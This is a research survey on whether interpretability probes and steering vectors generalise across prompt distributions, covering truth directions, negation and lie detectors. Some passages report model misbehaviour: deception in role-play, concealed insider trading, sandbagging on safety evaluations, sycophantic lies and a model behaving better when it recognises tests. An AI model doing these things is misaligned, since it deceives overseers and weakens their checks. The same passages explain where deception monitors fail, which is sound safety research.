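Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a similar result with probes for harmful requests. They trained each probe on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and one of two sets of harmful prompts. The probes were at least 98.8 per cent accurate on held-out examples from the same sets, but detected only between 0 and 43 per cent of the requests in two new sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench.

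The format of the prompts may explain much of the loss in accuracy. One of the harmful training sets consists of questions, while AdvBench and HarmBench, like Alpaca, contain mostly instructions. Probes trained with the questions did worst, detecting at most 15 per cent of the new harmful requests. These accuracies were measured at a fixed threshold, so a poorly chosen threshold could also explain some of the loss.

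Wang and colleagues tested the role of phrasing more directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original kind of request classified 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased harmless versions from AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes classified 83 to 100 per cent of them as harmless. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases mostly scored above 95 per cent on held-out source data, so high accuracy there does not require a probe to use anything beyond wording.

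Other probes seem to use more than wording. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares harmful-request probes with classifiers that use only the words. The probes clearly outperformed them on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset also failed on another. Further training of the models harmed the probes less than the change of prompts did. Their AUROC stayed similar even when the training rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees.

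The problem extends beyond harm and English. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a 37.9 per cent drop in performance outside the training distribution for probes of a writer's language proficiency. The probes tended to pick up the language and topic of the text instead of proficiency.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) used an image classifier to measure how accurately a probe can detect a concept when it has learned only from things that tend to appear with it. To train a horse probe on images without horses, they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then collected 50 horse-free images that this probe wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to separate these from other horse-free images. Across 148 concepts, probes trained the second way detected the concept with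 an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary probes and 50 per cent for chance. The directions from the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The training sets were small and the model was not a language model, but the results suggest how much of a probe's accuracy can come from things that usually appear with a concept.

A probe can succeed when the network has learned nothing about the concept. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) describes a simulation that passed two hidden quantities through an untrained network with random weights. When the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly. The paper therefore proposes further tests, including whether a probe trained on images in one visual style works in another. The simulation's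 version of this test used values outside the training range. Trained networks passed it more easily than random ones, but very wide random networks did nearly as well. Transfer is therefore better evidence than held-out accuracy that a network represents a quantity in a simple linear way, though it is not proof.

### A steering vector with different effects in two settings

Suppose a vector raises the rate of a desired behaviour by 0.6 in chat prompts and lowers it by 0.1 in prompts that involve tools. If 90 per cent of the source prompts are chat, the average effect is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.53. If only 20 per cent of the target prompts are chat, the average effect is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.04. The average falls because the mix of prompts changes, while the vector, its strength, the model and the effect within each setting stay the same.

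A researcher who had recorded the setting of each source prompt, and not only the average of 0.53, could predict the 0.04 in advance from the share of tool prompts in the target alone. If the source had contained no tool prompts, the researcher could not have measured the −0.1 or recovered it by reweighting. The target average also hides that the vector is harmful in four fifths of the prompts. The average effect becomes negative once chat prompts make up less than one seventh of the target.

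Reweighting by setting can still go wrong, as reweighting by language skill did in the New York example. Tool prompts are usually long. If length, rather than setting, changes the effect, and the target contains many long chats, the prediction will be wrong.

Models often write out their reasoning before answering, but they may follow a hint without mentioning it. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) added hints, such as a remark by a Stanford professor, that pointed to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions, and steered the models towards acknowledging the hints. In Gemma-3 12B, vectors built and tested on the same dataset raised the acknowledgement rate by 0.26 on MMLU, 0.10 on BBH and only 0.06 on GPQA, three standard question sets.

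The direction nevertheless transferred well. A vector built on one dataset worked about as well on another as a vector built there, so the size of the effect depended mainly on the target dataset. Someone who expected the MMLU result to hold on GPQA would have overestimated the effect more than fourfold, even with an equally good direction. A vector can also work on the target dataset when steering fails on the source. In Qwen-3.5 9B, steering did nothing useful on MMLU or BBH, but vectors built on those datasets still raised acknowledgement on GPQA.

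These results show that the effect depends on the dataset, but not which property of the dataset's questions matters. Without knowing that property, nobody can use the three figures to predict the effect on a fourth dataset.

The vector could also have increased acknowledgement by drawing the model's attention to the hint and making it rely on the hint more. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on MMLU. The model chose the hinted answer about as often with steering (35 per cent of the time) as without (32 per cent), while the share of those answers that left the hint unmentioned fell from 31 to 5 per cent. This matters for transfer because a vector that worked by making one hint more noticeable would be less likely to work on others.

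### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

Researchers often steer along the direction of a fitted probe. This adds the assumption that the model uses the direction that best predicts a concept, which may not be true. Bajwa and Poesio note that inference-time intervention, a method from 2023, already separated probing from steering. It used probes to choose where in the model to intervene, and it introduced steering along the difference of means.

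Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain one way that the jobs come apart. They studied probes that predict a number by linear regression. If one splits the activations into uncorrelated components, the probe's weight on each component is

weight = covariance with the target quantity / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights. With no penalty, a component that hardly varies receives a large weight as soon as it has any chance relation to the target quantity. The probe can then predict well by reading faint components that have no influence on the output.

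They tested this on Llama-2-7B with people's birth years. They took the activation for one person and replaced its component along the probe's direction with the value from another person, which should move the model's guess towards the other person's decade of birth. The unregularised probe fitted the data best, but swapping along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A regularised probe fitted less well but reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained on the results of interventions reduced it to 6.4. The regularised probe was 26 degrees from that trained direction, and the unregularised probe 85 degrees.

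The unregularised probe's predictions became much worse on new people, so an ordinary held-out test would have revealed the problem in Llama. The same test would not have revealed it in a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied, because the unregularised probe still predicted held-out data better than the regularised one, even though intervening along the unregularised probe's direction also did almost nothing there.

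Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions in three language models. Each direction has the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ describes how activations vary within each class and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions along which members of the same class differ widely. As λ grows, the result approaches the plain difference of means. To keep the comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker applied every direction at the strength that changed the model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount.

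Probing worked best at a small λ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the difference of means. Steering always worked best with a direction closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 per cent better. That gain shrank or vanished when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering.

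The correction at a small λ, like the tilt of logistic regression, may stop helping on new prompts. Sadeghi and Becker did not test this, since their held-out texts came from the same datasets as the training texts. But their results mean that a probe's AUROC cannot replace a test of steering. Across the four kinds of hint they tried on GPQA, Nguyen and colleagues likewise found no relation between how well a probe detected acknowledgement and how much steering changed it.

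### What successful steering identifies

Joshi and colleagues use steering as one of their case studies. If the output changes steadily with α, this shows that the vector controls the behaviour on the tested prompts. Papers often make the stronger claim that the model "represents honesty" or has a refusal variable, which is about how the model normally works. But the vector might mix several concepts, or push the model through a route it never uses without steering. Joshi and colleagues would accept transfer to other distributions as one kind of evidence for the stronger claim. Researchers therefore need to test for transfer and cannot infer it from the vector's name.

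The name given to a direction depends on the contrasting prompts used to find it. If all the honest examples are formal and all the dishonest ones informal, the data can't show whether the direction represents honesty or formality. Distinguishing the two requires examples that are honest but informal or dishonest but formal.

Steering results also don't identify a unique vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that if J(x)v₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, at least at small strengths. They added random perpendicular directions to vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in two models, and the outputs hardly changed. They also compared the difference of means with the direction along which activations varied most. The two had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the average trait scores of their outputs differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.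 The sentiment result is hard to interpret because two vectors that point in largely opposite directions may produce the same sentiment simply because neither changes it much.

J depends on the prompt, which matters for transfer because a component that has no effect on any source prompt may have one on a target prompt. Two vectors that are interchangeable on the source prompts may therefore behave differently on the target prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that the equivalence held across several prompt distributions. This is some reassurance for ordinary traits, but the mathematics does not guarantee that the equivalence will hold on a new distribution.

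Joshi and colleagues surveyed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to find out how often researchers claim more than their methods support. They placed each method on a rung of the causal ladder, and did the same for each claim based on its wording. For example, "is decodable from" belongs on the lowest rung and "encodes" on the highest. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 per cent were on a higher rung than the method behind them, and 12.4 per cent were two rungs higher, typically because a paper had used a probe and concluded that the model "encodes" something.

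The survey's figures are approximate. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, originally classified the claims, and seven models that repeated the task agreed only moderately on the classifications. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean no more than "is decodable from", and Joshi and colleagues counted hedged claims as if they were unhedged. When they reclassified the claims whose only fault was a conventional phrase, the share fell to 47 per cent. They stress that the result concerns wording and does not show that the findings are wrong. A reader who wants to reuse a direction should still check what the experiment did, because the verb in the abstract is not a reliable description of it.

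### Whether success on proxy tasks is enough

Some researchers doubt that all this theory is necessary. Neel Nanda and colleagues set out the alternative in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They recommend choosing a goal that matters for safety and then a *proxy task*, a measurable problem in today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. Success on a good proxy task would change a researcher's mind about that progress. Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest methods first, including probes and steering vectors, and keeping what works.

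Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0 per cent, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had computed the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little about what else was happening in the model. Nanda and colleagues conclude that partial understanding can be enough.

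The audit did not have to assume that the vector's effect would carry over from the pair of prompts to the tests, because Anthropic ran the steered model on the tests themselves. The meaning of the 8 per cent is less certain. The vector may have revealed how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, or it may have made the model behave worse by disturbing it in some other way. Nanda and colleagues call this uncertainty a core difficulty of such work.

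Joshi and colleagues reply that the pragmatic view assumes what it tries to avoid. Success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would also produce success on the proxy but failure on the goal. Both sides cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret. Researchers had hoped these probes would generalise better to new distributions, but they mostly did not. Nanda and colleagues say researchers could have learned this only from proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues say the failure was predictable because the training data had never determined which features should generalise.

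*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* rejects the pragmatic turn for a different reason. It defends the older aim of fully understanding how networks work, arguing that this makes it much easier to find out what is actually going on. With complete understanding, we would also know which features a direction contains, but nobody has that for a large model.

Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could pass a benchmark and miss real strategic deception, and they urge researchers to test on different distributions. If a developer can collect and label the prompts on which a direction will run, testing it on them is better than any argument from a diagram. The disagreement matters in practice mainly when those prompts are unavailable, as with deception by future models. Researchers must then test on proxy prompts,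 which may share incidental features with the source prompts. In the worked example, a probe that relied on format would score 0.99 on any new dataset in which format agreed with the concept 90 per cent of the time.

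## Truth directions across subjects, conversation formats and kinds of lie

Truth is a convenient concept for testing transfer because simple statements of fact are easy to label. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on statements about five subjects, such as animals and companies, and found that the classifiers worked fairly well on a sixth. Marks and Tegmark found similar transfer with linear probes. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

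True statements are often also likely ones, so the probes might have measured how probable the text was. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training other probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on the Spanish statements, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. So probability alone could not explain how well the truth probes transferred.

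Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that a much simpler change, negating the statements, made the classifiers fail. They trained Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers, which are small neural networks rather than single directions, on activations from LLaMA-30B. When they left scientific facts out of the training data, the classifiers were still 81 to 83 per cent accurate on them. On negated versions of the same facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was 37 to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53 and 60 per cent. They concluded that the classifiers had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not more generally.

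### Why negation can reverse a probe

Marks and Tegmark suggested that such a feature might be how closely the things named in a statement are associated. Paris and France are closely associated, so an affirmative statement that links them is usually true, but "Paris is not in France" is false. A probe trained only on affirmative statements may partly measure this nuisance feature, whose relation to truth reverses when the statement contains "not".

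Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, described the problem geometrically. They found that true and false statements separate within a plane, which two directions define. Along the general truth direction, t_G, true statements always lie on the same side. Along the polarity direction, t_P, true statements lie on one side if they are affirmative and on the other if they are negated. Let τ be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Then, roughly,

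activation = shared part + τ t_G + τp t_P

A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, while negated statements separate along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the probe transfers to negated statements only when t_G is longer than t_P. Suppose t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2), so the probe's direction is (1, 2). A true negated statement at (1, −2) scores 1 − 4 = −3, while a false one scores 3, so the ranking is reversed. If t_P were (0, 1), both statements would score 0. If it were (0, 0.5), the true one would score 0.75 and the false one −0.75, and the probe would transfer.

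A single model can go through all these stages across its layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity direction explains about 38 per cent and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explains about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction dominates. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities classified new affirmative statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On their negations, its AUROC was near 0 in layers 4 to 10, but it transferred well in the middle layers.

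One remedy is to train on negated statements as well as affirmative ones, which Marks and Tegmark found improved transfer. Bürger and colleagues built a detector that estimates both directions. *Truth is Universal* reports that it was 94 per cent accurate on simple statements and 95 per cent accurate on more complex scenarios in which the model itself produced the lies. Logistic regression reached 79 per cent on those scenarios. In an online discussion of the paper, Bürger could not rule out that the general direction was itself a mixture of other features. If one of those features reversed in, say, French text, the detector could fail there just as the earlier probes had failed on negation.

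The choice of layer does not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used layers near the end of the model. The model itself may matter more. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so the reversal disappears in more capable models, but a probe that passes may still be too inaccurate to use.

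### Conversations, questions and harder tasks

People mostly ask chatbots questions, so a truth probe has to work on more than isolated statements. Bao and colleagues tested whether probes trained on simple statements also work on questions and answers, using Llama-3.1-8B. On the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, these probes generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. The researchers also had the model answer trivia questions repeatedly and discarded the fifth of answers that the probe classed as false. Of the remaining answers, 64 per cent were correct, compared with 55 per cent of all the answers.

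Transfer was worse when the conversation continued after the lie. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned about 5,200 statements into short conversations that end with an assistant making a true or false claim, then made longer versions by adding small talk after the claim. In both models they tested, probes trained on the plain statements transferred well to the short conversations but very poorly to the long ones. Training on the short conversations did not help with the long ones.

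Ichmoukhamedov and Martens always took the activation at the last token, so in a long conversation the probe scored the end of the small talk instead of the end of the claim. The direction might still have worked if they had applied it at the claim itself. They improved transfer substantially by ending every conversation, in both training and testing, with a fixed request to check it for lies. A control request to count letters also improved transfer, but by less. Part of the benefit therefore came from making the last tokens the same everywhere.

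They also subtracted the average activation for each format and topic before fitting or testing a probe. This tests the direction separately from any shift in the scores. But someone with a single new conversation has no average to subtract, so good accuracy in this experiment doesn't mean that a fixed threshold would work on a new format.

Asking the model to judge a statement can also change the truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the directions from the two versions were almost perpendicular, and probes trained on bare statements transferred inconsistently. But directions from differently worded questions were closely aligned, and adding such questions improved transfer between subjects. For example, probes trained on equations with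 two operations transferred only weakly to city facts when no question was added, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 when one was.

Transfer was poor even within one subject when the statements became harder. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities were in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations did contain usable information about whether those statements were true. However, longer lists also make longer sentences, and the experiment did not separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

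For medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that the truth direction stayed largely intact when the register changed, such as from formal to informal language, but failed with negation and when the corpus changed.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven question sets to predict whether a model's own answer is correct. This is related to whether a given statement is true but not the same, because a model can give a wrong answer without representing it as false. Probes transferred between three sets of general-knowledge questions, but poorly to and from biology and mathematics. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues concluded that models have several "geometries of truth" that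 cannot be reconciled.

### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile these results. They propose that some of a model's truth directions separate true from false in every domain, some in only one, and many in several but not all. A probe trained on one domain can pick up any mixture of these directions, so a general direction may exist even if the probe fails to transfer.

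For the main experiments they used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and statements of five types:

- Definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides".
- Empirical, such as the boiling point of water.
- Logical, such as a valid inference from two premises.
- Fictional, such as a fact about Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*.
- Ethical, where the assistant says whether a described action is wrong.

They added two unusual kinds of lie. For *sycophantic lies*, they first asked the model a science question to get its answer without pressure. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who preferred some answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. Each lie was paired with an honest reply to the same question and biography, but with the user preferring the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in both, so a probe could not succeed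 just by detecting agreement. The model wrote all these replies itself.

For *expectation-inverted lies*, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, then supplied true and false statements as the replies. They labelled the false statements honest, because the user had asked for falsehoods, and the true statements lies.

The probes used logistic regression on activations at layer 33, averaged over the assistant's words. Ying and colleagues also tested them on three existing sets of deceptive behaviour, to which the probes transferred selectively. The main results, as AUROCs, were:

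| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | New examples of the same kind | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional statements | Empirical statements | 0.99 |
| Any of the five truth types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional statements | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five truth types | About 0.28 |
| All kinds together | New examples of each kind | High throughout |

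The high transfer among the five truth types is slightly inflated, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and fitting method that gave the best transfer among those types. That choice cannot explain a gap as large as 0.99 versus 0.55.

Two results make it less likely that the failure on sycophantic lies came from the form of the replies, which name a lettered option instead of stating a fact. Bao and colleagues' probes transferred from statements to multiple-choice answers, though in a smaller model. Probes also transferred well to the ethical replies in Ying and colleagues' data, which, like the lettered answers, make sense only together with the question. Neither result rules out an effect of the long biographies, which the five truth types lack.

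The expectation-inverted result partly reflects the labels. A probe that perfectly tracked whether statements were literally true would rank these examples backwards and have an AUROC of 0, while a probe that perfectly tracked whether the assistant was doing what the user asked would have an AUROC of 1. The actual AUROC of about 0.55 is close to neither. In the other direction, the AUROC of 0.28 would be expected if the expectation-inverted probe had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed. Someone who wants to detect false statements might not count this as a failure, since the source and target define a lie differently.

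For the same reason, the joint probe cannot be measuring only literal truth. It classifies a true statement as honest in an ordinary conversation and as a lie after the instruction to be dishonest. A direction could produce both classifications if it represented whether the statement fits what the user asked for, much as the polarity direction combines truth with the presence of "not".

Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

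### What Mahalanobis cosine similarity measures

The directions for definitional and empirical truth had an ordinary cosine similarity near zero, even though a probe trained on one worked almost perfectly on the other. Ying and colleagues attribute this to directions in which activations hardly vary. The activations have 8,192 entries but vary mostly along fewer than 200 directions. A probe can have large weights along the remaining directions without much effect on its scores, but ordinary cosine similarity counts those weights in full.

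They therefore used *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*, which weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the directions of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose the two entries of the activations are uncorrelated, with a variance of 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8. Their Mahalanobis similarity is (1 − 0.09) / (1 + 0.09) = 0.83, because the second entry, where the directions have opposite signs, varies too little to affect the scores much.

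Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity. In simulations with five kinds of data, it always explained at least 95 per cent, while ordinary cosine similarity explained as little as 1 per cent.

Researchers cannot use the measure to forecast transfer to an unlabelled target, because one of its two directions comes from a probe fitted on labelled target data. Unlabelled target prompts would provide Σ but not that direction. Researchers who have the labels can measure the source probe's AUROC on the target directly.

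The algebra also makes the close fit less surprising. Mahalanobis cosine similarity is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data divided by the product of their standard deviations, which is the ordinary correlation between the scores. The target probe separates true from false almost perfectly, so a source probe whose scores closely follow the target's will also do well. The measure explains why a pair of probes transfers despite a low ordinary cosine similarity, but calculating it requires a probe that already works on the target task.

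Earlier claims that truth directions are perpendicular rest on low cosine similarities, which are weak evidence that two probes respond to different things. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions for correct answers to general science, biology and trick questions in five models, and found no cosine similarity above 0.31. Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between cosine similarity and transfer (R² = 0.35). However, they also measured poor transfer between tasks directly, and a better measure of similarity would not improve those results.

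### Whether joint training finds a direction that works on new kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues infer from the joint probe that a general truth direction exists, and that probes trained on single domains failed because they did not find it. The result shows that one direction can separate the classes in every training domain, but not that the domains have anything in common or that the direction would work on a new domain.

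A probe can separate true from false in several domains even if the model has no truth direction shared between them. Suppose truth affects only the first entry of the activation in domain A, only the second in domain B and only the third in domain C. A probe trained on A and B together can add their separate directions to get (1, 1, 0), which separates true from false perfectly in both. On C, its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. In a model with thousands of dimensions, a probe can combine many separate directions in this way.

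This example does not fit the five truth types, because probes trained on one of them already worked on the others. It could fit sycophantic lies much better, since probes barely transferred between them and the truth types before joint training. The joint probe was trained on labelled examples of both unusual kinds of lie, and Ying and colleagues tested it only on new examples of the kinds in its training data. They raise the possibility that general directions are combinations of domain-specific ones, and warn that even a detector trained on varied data may miss new kinds of deception.

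The missing experiment is to train a probe on every kind of lie except one and test it on the one left out. Azizian and colleagues ran this type of test on their seven question sets, and performance dropped substantially on every set they left out. They also trained one probe on all seven sets, and it did about as well as a probe made by adding up the seven separate directions. This would be expected if joint training mostly collects separate directions. More complicated probes, which could send different inputs to different classifiers, transferred no better.

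A stricter threshold did not solve the problem either. Azizian and colleagues wanted at most 30 per cent of a new task's wrong answers to pass as correct. With the default threshold, an average of 34 per cent passed, and in the worst fifth of cases 69 per cent or more did. The most cautious method of setting the threshold reduced the average to 9 per cent, but it also reduced the share of correct answers that passed from 52 to 24 per cent.

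Training on more varied data may still help. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 per cent accuracy on others, but probes trained on more than 40 transferred well. Six training tasks may have been too few for Azizian and colleagues' probes. Alternatively, the larger collection may have helped because it was more likely to include something close to the target. In either case, a developer could not tell from success on the training domains whether the probes covered a new kind of lie.

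### Removing directions to see what remains

To show that both general and specific directions exist, Ying and colleagues used *concept erasure*, which removes information about a concept from activations. The simplest version fits a probe and removes the component of every activation along its direction. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, then

h ← h − (h · v)v

A new probe trained on the altered activations must find a different direction. Repeating the process gives a series of perpendicular directions that each separate true from false.

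Ying and colleagues first did this with all domains together and obtained five directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85 per cent on logical statements to 100 per cent on a set of insider-trading scenarios, and the later ones also did well across domains. Several perpendicular directions therefore work across domains, so there is no single general truth direction. They then removed these directions, along with others that only some of the domains shared, and trained a probe on each domain separately. The new probes were accurate on their own domain but mostly near chance on the others.

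A second experiment used LEACE, a method that alters activations so that no linear probe can predict a chosen concept. Ying and colleagues erased truth for one of the five types and then trained new probes on every domain. These probes could no longer classify the erased type, but they remained almost perfect on their own types. They still transferred to some domains but not others, depending on which type had been erased. This suggests that different groups of domains share different directions.

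They also fitted a mathematical model to the results, and it attributed most of the truth information to directions shared by three to six domains. This estimate relies on the assumption that a probe's performance is a simple sum of contributions from each group of shared directions, so it is less certain than the observation that transfer fails selectively.

### How further training changes truth directions

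A base model has learned only to predict text, while a chat model has had further training to behave as an assistant. Ying and colleagues found that this further training made models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. They trained probes on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base version to 0.62 in the chat version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

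The change also appeared in two Qwen models, but only with stronger regularisation, so its size depends partly on the fitting method. Even in the base models, transfer was too weak for a reliable detector.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the new arrangement may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The two changes occur together in their experiment, but it does not test whether one causes the other. It does show that developers should retest a truth probe after training a model further, even if the prompts stay the same.

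Transfer is sometimes better after further training. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes on statements about city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions, and tested each probe on the other subjects. The probes generally transferred better in chat models than in the versions without chat training. Training a model as an assistant could make its representations of ordinary facts more alike across subjects, while separating them from its representations of answers meant to please a user.

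### Steering with general and specific directions

The direction that works in the most domains is not necessarily the best one for steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 factual questions. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured how steering changed the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers.

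Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5 per cent. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduces those odds by about 7 per cent. The effects were largest when the model already gave the correct answer a much higher probability, and minimal when it gave the wrong answer the higher probability. Steering along the specific directions therefore reinforced knowledge the model already used and did little to correct its mistakes.

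All the test questions were factual, which favoured directions from factual domains. The specific direction for sycophancy, for example, did more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction performed badly because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The directions could have ranked differently on a test of sycophantic answers.

Ying and colleagues' choice of logistic regression to fit their probes may also have weakened the steering. Marks and Tegmark computed truth directions from statements about cities and used them to steer LLaMA-2-13B on statements about Spanish words. Their measure is 0 if steering has no effect and 1 if it makes the model label false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression scored 0.13, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate at classifying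 the Spanish statements.

In the same experiment, a difference-of-means direction computed from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, although probes trained on that text were poor at detecting truth in general. Likely Spanish statements are nearly always true, so the direction could have worked by making the model treat false statements as more probable. On negated statements, where probability and truth often point in opposite directions, it might have the opposite effect.

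## Deception probes tested on other deception datasets

In 2025 Apollo Research trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to detect the apparent intention to deceive rather than false statements. It used the paired prompts described earlier, which tell the model to be honest in one version and deceptive in the other. The probe would be useful only if the difference between these versions also appears when a model deceives for some other reason.

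### What Apollo's figures compare

Apollo tested the probe on scenarios that were much richer than its training statements. In the role-play scenarios, the model plays a character with a reason to lie, and a user asks about it. In the insider-trading scenarios, the model conceals that it traded on inside information. In the sandbagging scenarios, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. The probe separated deceptive from honest replies with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999.

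*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces the role-play result using the same model and training pairs, and reports an AUROC of 0.963. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of 1,000 ordinary replies from the Alpaca dataset, the probe caught 86.7 per cent of the deceptive role-play replies.

This threshold does not limit false alarms on honest replies in the role-play scenarios, and those replies may resemble the deceptive ones much more than ordinary chat does. According to Bajwa and Poesio, Apollo's probe distinguished deceptive replies from honest ones about as well as from unrelated text. But Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the probe also sometimes gave high scores to completely honest replies.

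### Smaller models and a different source

In August 2026 an independent researcher tested transfer between Apollo's role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging datasets in five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the researcher trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two, which gave 30 cross-dataset tests.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
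|---|---|---|
| One dataset | Held-out examples from the same dataset | 0.88 to 0.91 (means) |
| One dataset | Another dataset | 0.468 (mean of 30 tests) |
| Role-play | Sandbagging | 0.157 to 0.273 (five models) |

Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging gave strongly reversed scores in all five tests, which pulled the overall mean AUROC down to 0.468. The mean of the other 25 tests is about 0.52, close to chance. Multiplying the scores by −1 would have raised the sandbagging AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that the sign was wrong.

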